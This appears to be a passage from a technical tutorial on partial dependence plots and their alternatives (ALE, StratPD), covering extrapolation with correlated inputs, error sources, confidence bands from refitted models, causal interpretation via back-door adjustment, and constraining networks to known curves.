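Hooker and Mentch recommend several replacements for permutation importance. We can draw new values of the input from its conditional distribution given the other inputs, so the altered rows stay realistic. We can also drop or shuffle the input, train a new model on the changed data, and see how much accuracy falls. In their simulations, these scores gave the same ranking for all three kinds of model. The title of the later version with Siyu Zhou, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), continues with the warning that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

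However, these scores also depend on how well the other inputs predict the one being scored. For a linear model, they are all proportional to the squared coefficient times the variance of the input that the other inputs can't predict. When x₁ equals x₂, that variance is zero, so both inputs score zero in all three formulas above. In the ten-input test, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct conditional importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, although its coefficient stays at 1. Such a score is useful for deciding whether to keep collecting x₁, but not for finding out whether the model responds to it.

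Hooker and Mentch offer less help with plots. They suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the input's value is plausible for that row. Averaging only the solid parts would mix the effect of x₂ into the curve, because different rows would enter the average at different values of x₁. They also suggest fitting an additive model to the data, or to the black box's predictions, and plotting the additive model's terms.

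### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), has become the best-known replacement for the PD plot. He proposed it in 2016, and Apley and Jingyu Zhu published the final version in 2020. The idea is to change each row only slightly, so that it stays close to a real case, and to build the curve from many such small changes:

1. Divide the range of the input into bins, usually with equal numbers of rows.
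2. For each row, make two predictions, with the input set to the lower and to the upper edge of the row's own bin, and subtract the first from the second.
3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Starting from the left, add up the averages.
5. Subtract a constant, so that the curve averages zero over the data.

For a smooth model and very narrow bins, this becomes

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x given X = z] dz − constant

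where the integral runs from the lowest value of the input up to x, and ∂f/∂x is the slope of the model's output along the input under study. The average is conditional, as in an M-plot, but it is an average of differences. In an additive model, g(x) + h(c), the term h(c) is the same in both predictions for a row and cancels, so ALE recovers g even with correlated inputs.

Suppose the data are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), with one bin from 0 to 2 and another from 2 to 4. For the model 2x₁ − x₂, the row (1, 1) gives 3 at the upper edge and −1 at the lower edge, a difference of 4, and so do all the other rows. For the three models that agree on the data, the results are:

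| Model | Average difference in each bin | Accumulated at 0, 2, 4 | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 2 | 0, 2, 4 | −3, −1, 1 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **2x₁ − x₂** | 4 | 0, 4, 8 | −6, −2, 2 |

The slopes are 1, 0 and 2, as they were for partial dependence. Narrower bins don't change this. With bins of width w, the differences are w, 0 and 2w, so dividing by w always gives the same slopes. Shrinking w moves the altered rows closer to the data, but even the smallest step changes x₁ without changing x₂, which never happens in the data. We therefore can't use ALE to determine which of the three formulas is right.

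An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve can be unaffected by a model's behaviour far from the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A model correctly predicts x₁ when the inputs differ by at most 0.5, but its prediction is 10 too high when they differ by more. If x₁ is set to the same value in every row, the prediction is too high in a share |x₁ − 0.5| of the rows, so the partial dependence (PD) curve is x₁ + 10 × |x₁ − 0.5|, with a standard deviation of 1.47. The ALE curve, with any bins narrower than 0.5, is the straight line x₁ minus a constant, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The PD standard deviation is about five times too large because the PD curve includes predictions that no real case would receive.

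In a less artificial comparison, Apley generated 200 cases from x₁ + x₂² plus noise, with both inputs close to the line x₂ = x₁, fitted a neural network, and repeated this 50 times. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated R² of around 0.97. The ALE curves were close to the true line and the true parabola every time, but many of the PD curves were so far off that he considers them of little use. The difference can disappear with real data. He found the PD and ALE plots nearly identical for a boosted tree model of income fitted to 30,162 people from the US census. The ALE curves took about nine seconds each and the PD curves about nine minutes, because ALE needs only two predictions per row, however many bins there are.

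### The standard deviation of an ALE curve

We can take the standard deviation of an ALE curve instead of a PD curve. This measures how far the output typically moves from its mean when we add up the average local effects along the input. If the inputs are independent or the model is additive, the two curves have the same shape and this standard deviation equals I.

PD and ALE curves differ when correlated inputs interact. Take f = x₁ × x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation r. The PD curve of x₁ is flat, so its standard deviation, I, is zero. The slope of the output along x₁ is x₂, which averages r × z among cases with x₁ = z. The ALE curve is therefore r(x₁² − 1)/2, with a standard deviation of 0.71 × |r|. (Apley's 2016 version leaves out the division by two.) As r approaches 1, the output approaches x² for every real case. Each ALE curve then takes half of this parabola,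 while both PD curves stay flat. Apley finds it unclear which answer is more meaningful and thinks that, with an interaction this strong, one shouldn't interpret either curve without the surface for the pair of inputs.

Borgonovo and colleagues built two other scores from the ALE differences. One averages the squared differences directly, without accumulating them, so it shrinks towards zero as the bins get narrower. In the ten-input test, both its values and its ranking were far from the truth. The other divides each difference by the width of its bin before squaring. It gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as a measure of the model's response should.

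### Grömping's case for partial dependence

Grömping accepts that PD curves suffer badly from extrapolation, but she argues that they at least aim at the right target. Her test is what each method would show if the model were correct everywhere. In her formula, the correlation doesn't affect the PD slope of x₂, but it does change the slope of the ALE curve:

| Correlation | PD slope | ALE slope at x₂ = 40 | ALE slope at x₂ = 50 | ALE slope at x₂ = 60 |
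|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.9** | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| **0** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

The formula is linear in x₂ for any fixed x₁, yet the ALE curve for x₂ bends, in opposite directions for positive and negative correlations, because it includes part of the interaction with x₁. Apley replies that we shouldn't expect the separate curves to exclude an interaction between correlated inputs. Grömping answers that the same excuse would justify M-plots, which everyone rejects, and calls ALE plots defective. Unlike partial dependence, ALE also fails to recover the factors of a product when the inputs are correlated.

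The bent ALE curve has some merit. With a correlation of −0.9, cases with x₂ = 40 have an average x₁ of 13.6, and for these cases a small increase in x₂ raises the output by 0.86 per unit. The PD slope of 0.5 describes a population in which every case has been moved to x₂ = 40 but has kept its old x₁. The choice of curve hardly affects the standard deviation here, which is 2.50 for the PD curve and 2.58 for the ALE curve.

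Her random forest results support ALE more strongly than her theory does. In the less accurate forest, with a correlation of −0.9, the PD curve of x₂ was almost flat. The ICE curves rose slightly near the actual cases and fell elsewhere, and their average mostly reflected the falling parts. The ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range but fell slightly at the ends. Partial dependence is the better summary of a model that is accurate everywhere, but flexible models fitted to strongly correlated data usually aren't.

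ALE also has practical drawbacks. An ALE curve is harder to explain because its height depends on an arbitrary constant, so it can't be read as an average prediction the way the height of a PD curve can. The rise between two distant points adds up small changes in different groups of cases, so it may not be the change that any one case would undergo. Each bin needs enough rows for a stable average, and an error in one bin shifts the rest of the curve. Categories must be put in order before we can accumulate changes across them.

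Grömping suggests a stratified PD plot. We divide the rows into groups by an input that is correlated with the plotted one, average the ICE curves within each group, and draw each average only over the plotted input's values that occur in that group. She tried this on a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars, whose engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. Predicted miles per gallon fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful.

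### Estimating effects without a fitted model

If equally accurate models give different curves, we might try to do without a model. Data on New York apartment rents prompted Parr and Wilson (2019, *Technical Report*) to consider this. They fitted a random forest, boosted trees, a linear model and a neural network to 10,000 listings, and the PD curves for the number of bathrooms differed starkly.

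StratPD works on the observed outcomes. It fits a decision tree to the outcome using every input except the one under study, and uses the tree only to group the rows into leaves where those other inputs are similar. Within each leaf, it orders the rows by the input under study and computes the slope of the outcome between neighbouring values. At each value of that input, it averages the slopes from all leaves that cover the value. It then adds up these averages from the lowest value upward, much as ALE does. A companion method for categorical inputs averages the differences between categories within each leaf.

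The results depend heavily on the size of the leaves. In large leaves, the other inputs still vary, and their effects distort the curve. In small leaves, the input under study may not vary at all, so there is no slope to compute. The worst case is two equal inputs. If the leaves match x₂ exactly, x₁ is constant in each leaf and the method can't produce a slope, which is arguably the right result because the data contain no information about the separate effect of x₁. If the leaves are wider, both inputs rise together and the method attributes their joint effect to x₁. Parr and Wilson warn that near-duplicate inputs can both end up with flat curves, and suggest using the leaves of a random forest to reduce the problem.

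StratPD reportedly gives correct results on artificial data with known effects, such as body weights that rise by 10 for each unit of height, and plausible results on real data. It handles only numerical outcomes and one input at a time, and it can't show interactions.

Parr and his co-authors turned these curves into a score, StratImpact, in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*. They shift each curve so that it is zero at the input's lowest value, then take its average distance from zero. They prefer this to the standard deviation, which they expect to be more sensitive to spikes. For y = x₁² + x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 3, x₁ scores twice as high as x₂ on StratImpact and about three times as high on the standard deviation.

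Measuring the curve from its value at the lowest input makes the score depend on the direction of the input's scale. Suppose the curve jumps from 0 to 1 a tenth of the way along the range. Its average distance from its starting value is 0.9. If we reverse the scale, for example by recording a building's age instead of its year of construction, the jump comes near the end and the score drops to 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.3 either way.

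The test of StratImpact used data on apartment rents, bulldozer auctions and flight delays, with 25,000 rows each, and the small Boston data set. It ranked the inputs by a version of the score that weights each value by how often it occurs, trained random forests on only the top-ranked inputs, and measured the error on held-out rows. The rankings were about as good as those from SHAP and permutation importance. For the bulldozers, the input that StratImpact ranked first gave about half the error of the input that the other two methods ranked first. But with boosted trees on the flight data, adding the inputs that StratImpact ranked lower helped little. The test measures how much the inputs help prediction, whereas the score is supposed to measure their effects, so the results are only indirect evidence that the effects are right.

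### Checks before trusting a curve

Regressing the input under study on the other inputs is a quick check for correlation. In Grömping's car data, the other inputs explain about 96 per cent of the variance of engine displacement, so most of the altered rows used to compute its PD curve will look unlike any real car. A low percentage is less conclusive, since a linear regression can miss a curved relationship.

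Grömping also recommends ICE curves with Goldstein's dots, which mark each row's actual value. If the curves look different near the dots than far from them, as they did in her forest, the average curve mostly reflects extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues compare the distribution of predictions for the altered rows with that for the real ones. Predicted home values of minus a million dollars are obvious in this comparison, but a forest's mistakes may not be, because they stay within the normal range.

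Drawing the ALE curve next to the PD curve takes little extra work. If they agree, as they did for the census data, extrapolation probably isn't distorting the PD curve much. If they disagree, the cause may be extrapolation or an interaction between correlated inputs, and a stratified plot can help show which. Agreement doesn't rule out the problem of the three formulas, where both methods gave the same answer for each model. To check for that problem, we have to fit several models of different kinds with similar accuracy and see whether the PD standard deviation stays roughly the same.

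If it doesn't, we can vary the correlated inputs together. Setting both x₁ and x₂ to 1, then 2, then 3 gives outputs of 1, 2 and 3 in all three formulas, with a standard deviation of 1. For importance scores, the most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know is likewise to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then train a new model. If the joint curve is stable from model to model but the separate curves are not, the data support a conclusion about the pair but not about either input alone.

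## Does the curve describe the world or only the model?

In the clinical example, the PD curve for ST depression climbs to about 0.7. We could use it to answer three different questions:

1. If we changed every patient's record to show severe ST depression, what risk would the model predict on average?
2. What would that average be if we used the true risks of patients with those records instead of the model's predictions?
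3. If we could change the ST depression of real patients, how many of them would have heart disease?

Almost by definition, the curve shows how the model's average prediction changes with a feature. It shows how the outcome varies with that feature in the world only if the model is accurate. Even with a perfect model, the curve could be wrong about the effect of changing the feature. For example, ST depression is a sign of heart trouble, so a drug that removed it from the electrocardiogram without doing anything else would presumably cure nobody.

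### Four sources of error

The second question is about the true regression function, which gives the expected outcome for each combination of inputs. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) treat the PD function of this regression function as the true curve, and the PD curve of a fitted model as an estimate of it. They point out that the true curve may not exist if the inputs are strongly correlated, because the expected outcome is undefined for combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man.

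Where the true curve does exist, they split the expected squared error of the model's PD function into a squared bias and a variance. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, extend this to the curve that people actually compute, which averages over a limited number of rows. At each value of x,

expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

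If we fitted the same kind of model to many different training sets and averaged the predictions, the model bias would be the gap between these averages and the truth, averaged over the complement inputs. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has this kind of error however much data we collect. The model variance is how much the PD function changes from one training set to the next.

The other two parts come from averaging over n rows instead of the whole population. Estimation bias is zero if the rows played no part in fitting the model. With training rows, it might not be. The estimation variance is

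(1/n) × Var(f(x, C))

which is the variance of the ICE curves' heights at x, divided by the number of rows. Ten times as many rows therefore reduce it to a tenth.

Much of this variance comes from the whole curve shifting up or down, which doesn't affect the PD standard deviation. If we remove these shifts by subtracting the curve's average, the formula uses the variance of the centred ICE curves. In an additive model, the centred ICE curves are all the same, so the centred estimation variance is zero and a single row would give the right shape. In general, the centred estimation variance, averaged over the curve, is the interaction variance from earlier, m² + s² − I², divided by n.

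### How large the errors are

Heiß and colleagues measured these errors on simulated data, where they knew the true curves. They used Friedman's test function, a physics formula for the interference of two waves, and this function with correlated inputs:

y = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ + noise

Here x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Each data set also contained two irrelevant inputs. The study fitted boosted trees and a model that adds up smooth curves and pairwise surfaces, both with carefully tuned settings and with settings chosen to overfit. It repeated everything 30 times, with 1,250 or 10,000 cases, and compared centred curves at 100 quantiles of the input.

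The table shows the errors in the tuned boosted trees' curve for x₁. Of the 1,250 cases, 1,000 went into fitting the model and 250 into computing the curve. The parts don't quite add up to the totals because of rounding and a small difference in divisors.

| | Friedman's function | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Squared bias** | 0.015 | 0.289 |
| **Model variance** | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| **Estimation variance** | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
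| **Mean squared error** | 0.042 | 0.301 |

For Friedman's function, the typical error is the square root of 0.042, or about 0.2. The true curve has a standard deviation of 2.17, so the estimate is quite good. For the function with correlated inputs, the true curve of x₁ is a straight line with a standard deviation of about 1, and the typical error is 0.55. Nearly all of this error is bias, presumably because the trees have to extrapolate into regions with no data. With 10,000 cases, the typical error is still 0.42. The tuned smooth model, which can represent the true formula, has a typical error of 0.09 with 1,250 cases and 0.04 with 10,000.

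A model that predicts better doesn't always have a more accurate curve. With 10,000 cases and correlated inputs, the overfitted trees predicted new cases less well than the tuned trees, but their curve for x₁ had a smaller typical error (0.32 against 0.42). For x₂, the tuned trees had the smaller error (0.35 against 0.52).

### Training data or holdout data?

Some practitioners prefer to average over the training data because it has more rows. Others worry about overfitting and prefer holdout data, which the model has not seen.

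The worry about using training rows instead of test rows makes sense for permutation importance, which needs the observed outcomes. A PD curve takes only the values of the complement inputs from the data, and these have much the same distribution in the training and test sets. If the model has overfitted, its curve will have false wobbles whichever rows we use.

Heiß and colleagues compared three strategies. The first fits the model and computes the curve on all the data. The second fits it on 80 per cent of the data and computes the curve on the other 20 per cent. The third is five-fold cross-validation, which fits five models, each on four fifths of the data, computes each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves. These are the variances of the curves for x₁ in Friedman's function, with 1,250 cases:

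| | Training data | Holdout data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PD, tuned trees** | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| **PD, overfitted trees** | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| **ALE, tuned trees** | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| **ALE, overfitted trees** | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

Holdout data did worst in every row. It leaves fewer cases for both fitting the model and computing the curve, and this affects ALE most because it divides those few cases among many bins. The bias of the PD curves hardly depended on the strategy. For the tuned trees with correlated inputs and 10,000 cases, it was 0.414 with training data, 0.420 with holdout data and 0.422 with cross-validation.

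It seems safe to compute PD curves on the training data, though cross-validation is better if the model may have overfitted. However, the evidence covers only two kinds of model and a handful of inputs, and nobody has worked out in theory how large the bias from training data can get.

### Confidence bands from refitted models

With real data we don't know the true curve, but we can measure how much our estimate of it varies. The method that takes the least computation keeps the model fixed and calculates an error band from the spread of the ICE curves at each x. This band captures only the error from averaging over a limited number of rows, so with enough rows it becomes very narrow, even if a slightly different training set would have produced a very different curve.

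Molnar and colleagues therefore refit the model:

1. Draw a random part of the data, for example 63 per cent of the rows, and fit the model to it.
2. Compute the PD curve on the remaining rows.
3. Repeat this about 15 times, and average the curves.
4. At each x, compute the variance of the m heights, s², and use it to put a band around the average.

If the refits were independent, the variance of the average would be s²/m. But they share most of their training data, so their curves are more alike than those of independent models would be. A correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed for measuring prediction error replaces 1/m with 1/m + c, where c is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set:

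variance of the average = (1/m + c) × s²

With 15 refits and a 63/37 split, 1/m is 0.07 and c is 0.58, so the correction makes the band about three times as wide. If the heights at some x have a standard deviation of 0.10, a 95 per cent band extends 0.17 either side of the average with the correction and 0.06 without it.

The correction greatly improves the coverage, which is how often the band contains its target. In simulations with linear models, single trees and random forests, the coverage of 95 per cent bands was 33 to 59 per cent without the correction and 80 to 98 per cent with it. More refits keep narrowing the band, but the data contain limited information, so the coverage eventually gets worse. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits.

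They also applied the method to a random forest fitted to the records of 918 patients, some with heart disease. The curve for age from a single forest had a bump at around 50. After they averaged 15 refits, the bump was smoother and the band was wider, so part of the original bump was noise that needed no medical explanation. They used the conditional average here, but PD curves can have the same problem.

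Some models, such as linear regressions and Gaussian processes, provide their own measure of uncertainty, which can be turned into a band without refitting. In another simulation, such bands had coverage of only about 35 per cent for a linear model of the right form, against 95 per cent for bands from refitting. This comparison is harsher than it needs to be. The model-based band leaves out the estimation variance, but in a linear model that variance only shifts the whole curve up or down, so it doesn't affect the slope or the PD standard deviation.

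The most important omission from a confidence band is model bias. The target in the coverage tests was the average curve that this kind of model would produce over many training sets, which may be far from the true curve. For the tuned trees with correlated inputs and 10,000 cases, the curve for x₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across data sets, so a band of two standard deviations would extend about 0.13 either way. The bias is typically 0.42, so most of the true curve would lie outside the band.

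The bands are also pointwise, meaning the 95 per cent applies at each x separately, so the chance that the whole curve stays inside them is lower.

Missing values add another kind of uncertainty. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, deleted up to 40 per cent of the values in simulated data, filled the gaps in various ways, and computed refitted bands as before. When they filled each gap only once, the bands were too narrow, because this approach treats the filled-in values as observed data. Coverage was generally better when they filled the gaps many times with different plausible values and combined the results. The average PD curves had very little bias with any method.

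### Why irrelevant inputs score above zero

Errors in the curve carry over to the PD standard deviation in a particular way. Let g(x) be the true centred curve and e(x) the error in the estimated one, also centred. The square of the estimated score is

average of [g(x) + e(x)]² = I² + 2 × average of g(x)e(x) + average of e(x)²

where I is the true score. If the error at each x averages zero over many training sets, so does the middle term. What remains is

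expected square of the estimated score = I² + average variance of the error

Averaging over many training sets partly cancels the errors in a curve, but not their squares. An input with no effect has I = 0, but its estimated score is positive if the model uses it at all.

For one of the irrelevant inputs that Heiß and colleagues added to Friedman's function, the tuned trees' curves had an average variance of 0.0083, so its typical score is √0.0083, or 0.09. That is within the range of 0.06 to 0.18 that Greenwell and Boehmke found for irrelevant inputs. With the same amount of noise in every curve, typical scores would be as follows:

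| True score | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical estimate** | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Large scores hardly change, but an input with a true score of 0.05 is practically indistinguishable from one with no effect. This noise floor depends on the model and the data. In the linear regression with 60 cases and 40 irrelevant inputs, it was 0.23.

Model bias can instead lower the score. Fitting methods often flatten curves deliberately to avoid fitting noise, which makes the middle term negative. For x₃ in Friedman's function, the true score is 1.49 and the tuned trees' curve had a typical bias of 0.18. The average curve could therefore have a standard deviation from about 1.3 to 1.7, and flattening would put it in the lower part of that range. So scores may be too low for strong inputs and too high for irrelevant ones.

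A simple benchmark is to add a shuffled copy of an input to the data, refit the model and compute the copy's score. The copy has the same distribution as the original but no relationship to the outcome. Repeating this about 20 times shows what scores noise alone can produce, and an input whose score isn't clearly higher may have no effect. The benchmark is too lenient for correlated inputs, though. Extrapolation can give an irrelevant input a rising curve if it is correlated with a relevant one, and the benchmark doesn't capture this because shuffling breaks the correlation.

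The refits used for a confidence band can also lower the noise floor. It is better to average the curves first and then take the standard deviation, since averaging the refits' separate scores keeps the upward bias of each. (Averaging doesn't hide real effects here, as it can with ICE curves, because the refits' curves all estimate the same thing.)

### When does a curve show a causal effect?

Suppose now that the model is perfect, so that f(x, c) is the true expected outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, begin with what they call a curious coincidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had published a formula in 1993 for working out the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. For the expected outcome, it is

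E[Y given do(X = x)] = ∫ E[Y given X = x, C = c] p(c) dc

The notation do(X = x) means that we set X to x ourselves instead of picking out the cases that happen to have that value. Here is Friedman's formula again:

PD(x) = ∫ f(x, c) p(c) dc

If f is the true regression function, the right-hand sides of Friedman's partial dependence formula and Pearl's back-door adjustment formula are the same. Both average over the marginal distribution of the complement inputs. Friedman chose the marginal distribution because averaging over it recovers the terms of additive and multiplicative models, and Pearl needed it because an intervention on X does not change the distribution of X's causes.

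Pearl's formula, known as the back-door adjustment, holds only under certain conditions, and we need a causal diagram to check them. This is a drawing with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A back-door path is a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that links X to Y and begins with an arrow into X. For example, if a factory pollutes the air and its noise also lowers the value of nearby homes, then

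pollution ← factory → home value

is a back-door path, and pollution will be related to home values even if nobody minds the pollution. *Methods in causal inference*, a 2024 tutorial, and Zhao and Hastie give the same two conditions for the complement inputs:

- None of them is an effect of X, direct or indirect.
- Together they block every back-door path from X to Y.

Including the factory's distance as an input would block the path above, if distance captures everything about the factory that matters. But including an input can also open a path that was closed. Suppose a complement input is an effect of two unrelated things, one of which influences X and the other Y. Among cases with the same value of that input, the two things become related, which links X to Y. Adding inputs to a model can therefore make its curve a worse guide to the causal effect of X, even if it improves the predictions.

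Zhao and Hastie ask for a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw the diagram, and a suitable plot. The data alone can't provide that knowledge. In their example, an extra hour of study raises a student's grade. A teacher could fit a model that predicts hours of study from grades, and its PD curve would rise, correctly describing the relationship. But giving a student a few more points wouldn't change how long that student had studied.

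For a real example, Zhao and Hastie return to the Boston housing data, which Harrison and Rubinfeld collected to find out how much people would pay for clean air. Zhao and Hastie assume that air pollution doesn't affect any of the other inputs, which seems reasonable for inputs like the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre. They also assume that the other inputs block every back-door path, which is much harder to be sure of. They fitted a random forest and two kinds of boosted or summed trees. The PD curves suggest that home values hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then drop. Harrison and Rubinfeld had assumed a smooth response in their theory. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from some difference between districts that the data don't record.

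### An effect that runs through another input

The first condition is easy to break, because people usually give a model every input they have. An input is called a mediator if X affects it and it in turn affects the outcome. A PD plot changes X but leaves the mediator unchanged, so it misses the part of X's effect that passes through the mediator.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, use an artificial example with parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, in arbitrary units:

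F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

P is uniform between 0 and 1.5, and the noise averages zero. Higher income raises school funding, which raises salaries, but it also lowers salaries directly (a strange assumption, but a useful one here). A perfect model would predict F − P². To compute its PD curve for P, we keep each school's funding as it is. Funding averages 1.69, so

PD(p) = 1.69 − p²

If we really changed parents' income, funding would change too, and the expected salary would be 2p³ − p².

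| Parents' income p | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PD curve** | 1.69 | 1.44 | 0.69 | −0.56 |
| **Expected salary after an intervention** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |

The PD curve falls by 2.25 over the range, while going from the lowest income to the highest actually raises the outcome by 4.5. Someone who read the plot as advice would conclude that helping poor parents harms their children's careers. The PD standard deviation for P is 0.67, compared with 1.26 for the curve of the total effect.

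The curve for funding doesn't have this problem, because income isn't an effect of funding and including it blocks the only back-door path, funding ← income → salary. The PD curve for F is therefore a correct causal curve with slope 1, so two plots of the same model can differ in causal meaning.

Loftus and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A PD plot shows the *natural direct effect* of an input on the model's predictions, which is the effect of changing that input while every other input keeps its value. This fits with Zhao and Hastie's result, because the direct effect of X is its whole effect if X doesn't affect any other input.

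To show the total effect, Loftus and colleagues add a causal model of the inputs. Take a row with P = 1 and F = 2.1. The formula for funding gives 2, so the noise in this row is 0.1. If we set P to 0.5, funding becomes 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, and the perfect model's prediction is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The ICE curve for the same row keeps F at 2.1 and gives 1.85. For each value of P, they average the new predictions over all rows, and they call the result a total dependence plot.

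We could also fit a new model without the mediator, which works here because P and S have no common causes. But we would then be explaining a different model, which may predict worse. Someone auditing a model already in use may even want the direct effect, for example to find out whether a lender's model responds to an applicant's age itself or only to things that change with age.

The causal model is an assumption, and a wrong one will give a wrong plot. If several are plausible, we can draw the curve for each, as Loftus and colleagues do for the salary example with and without the arrow from income to funding. The black box may also be wrong. When Loftus and colleagues fitted a random forest to the salary data, its PD curve for income rose, although the true direct effect is negative. This is probably because income and funding are closely related in these data, and random forests usually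 have difficulty with correlated inputs.

Even a correct total effect applies only while the rest of the world works as it did when the data were collected. Zhao and Hastie describe a program that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the finding to send them home would have removed the care that was keeping them alive.

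### Imposing a known curve on a model

Sometimes we know more about an effect than the data do. Engineers know, for instance, that the strength of concrete rises roughly with the logarithm of its age. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* describes a way to put this knowledge into a neural network. Instead of minimising only the prediction error, the training minimises

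(1 − λ) × average squared prediction error + λ × average squared gap between the network's PD curve and the known curve

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The user needs to know only the shape of the curve. For concrete, this is a + b × ln(age), and the program alternates between training the network and adjusting a and b.

It can measure the gap at the input's values in the data or at evenly spaced values, including some that the data don't cover. The choice mattered in a test where networks trained only on concrete up to 15 days old had to predict the strength of older samples. Unconstrained networks did badly. Constraining the curve at the ages in the data helped little or made the predictions worse, but constraining it at evenly spaced ages brought the error close to that of networks trained on the full range. A test on the acidity of lakes and rivers had a similar outcome.

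The constraint helps most when data are scarce. On a simulated product of two factors, networks with the constraint did about as well with 50 training cases as unconstrained ones did with 300, and much better than that when the points were evenly spaced. For concrete within the usual range of ages, the advantage disappeared by 100 cases. The constraint can help even if the assumed shape is only roughly right, but it slows training because the program has to keep recomputing the PD curve.

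A known curve can also show which model is right when correlated data can't. Of the three formulas that fitted equally well when x₁ and x₂ were equal in every row, only one had a PD curve for x₁ with a slope of 1, so knowing that slope would identify the right formula. A controlled experiment in which only x₁ changes can supply this knowledge, because it measures the effect that partial dependence aims to describe. Plotting field outcomes against x₁ gives the conditional average instead, and constraining the model to match that average would force the effects of other inputs into the PD curve.

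If a network is constrained during training to have a logarithmic PD curve, the curve is no evidence that concrete's strength depends on the logarithm of age. That evidence has to come from the network's predictions for concrete it wasn't trained on. The constraint also applies only to the average of the ICE curves, so individual curves can still have the wrong shape as long as their errors cancel.
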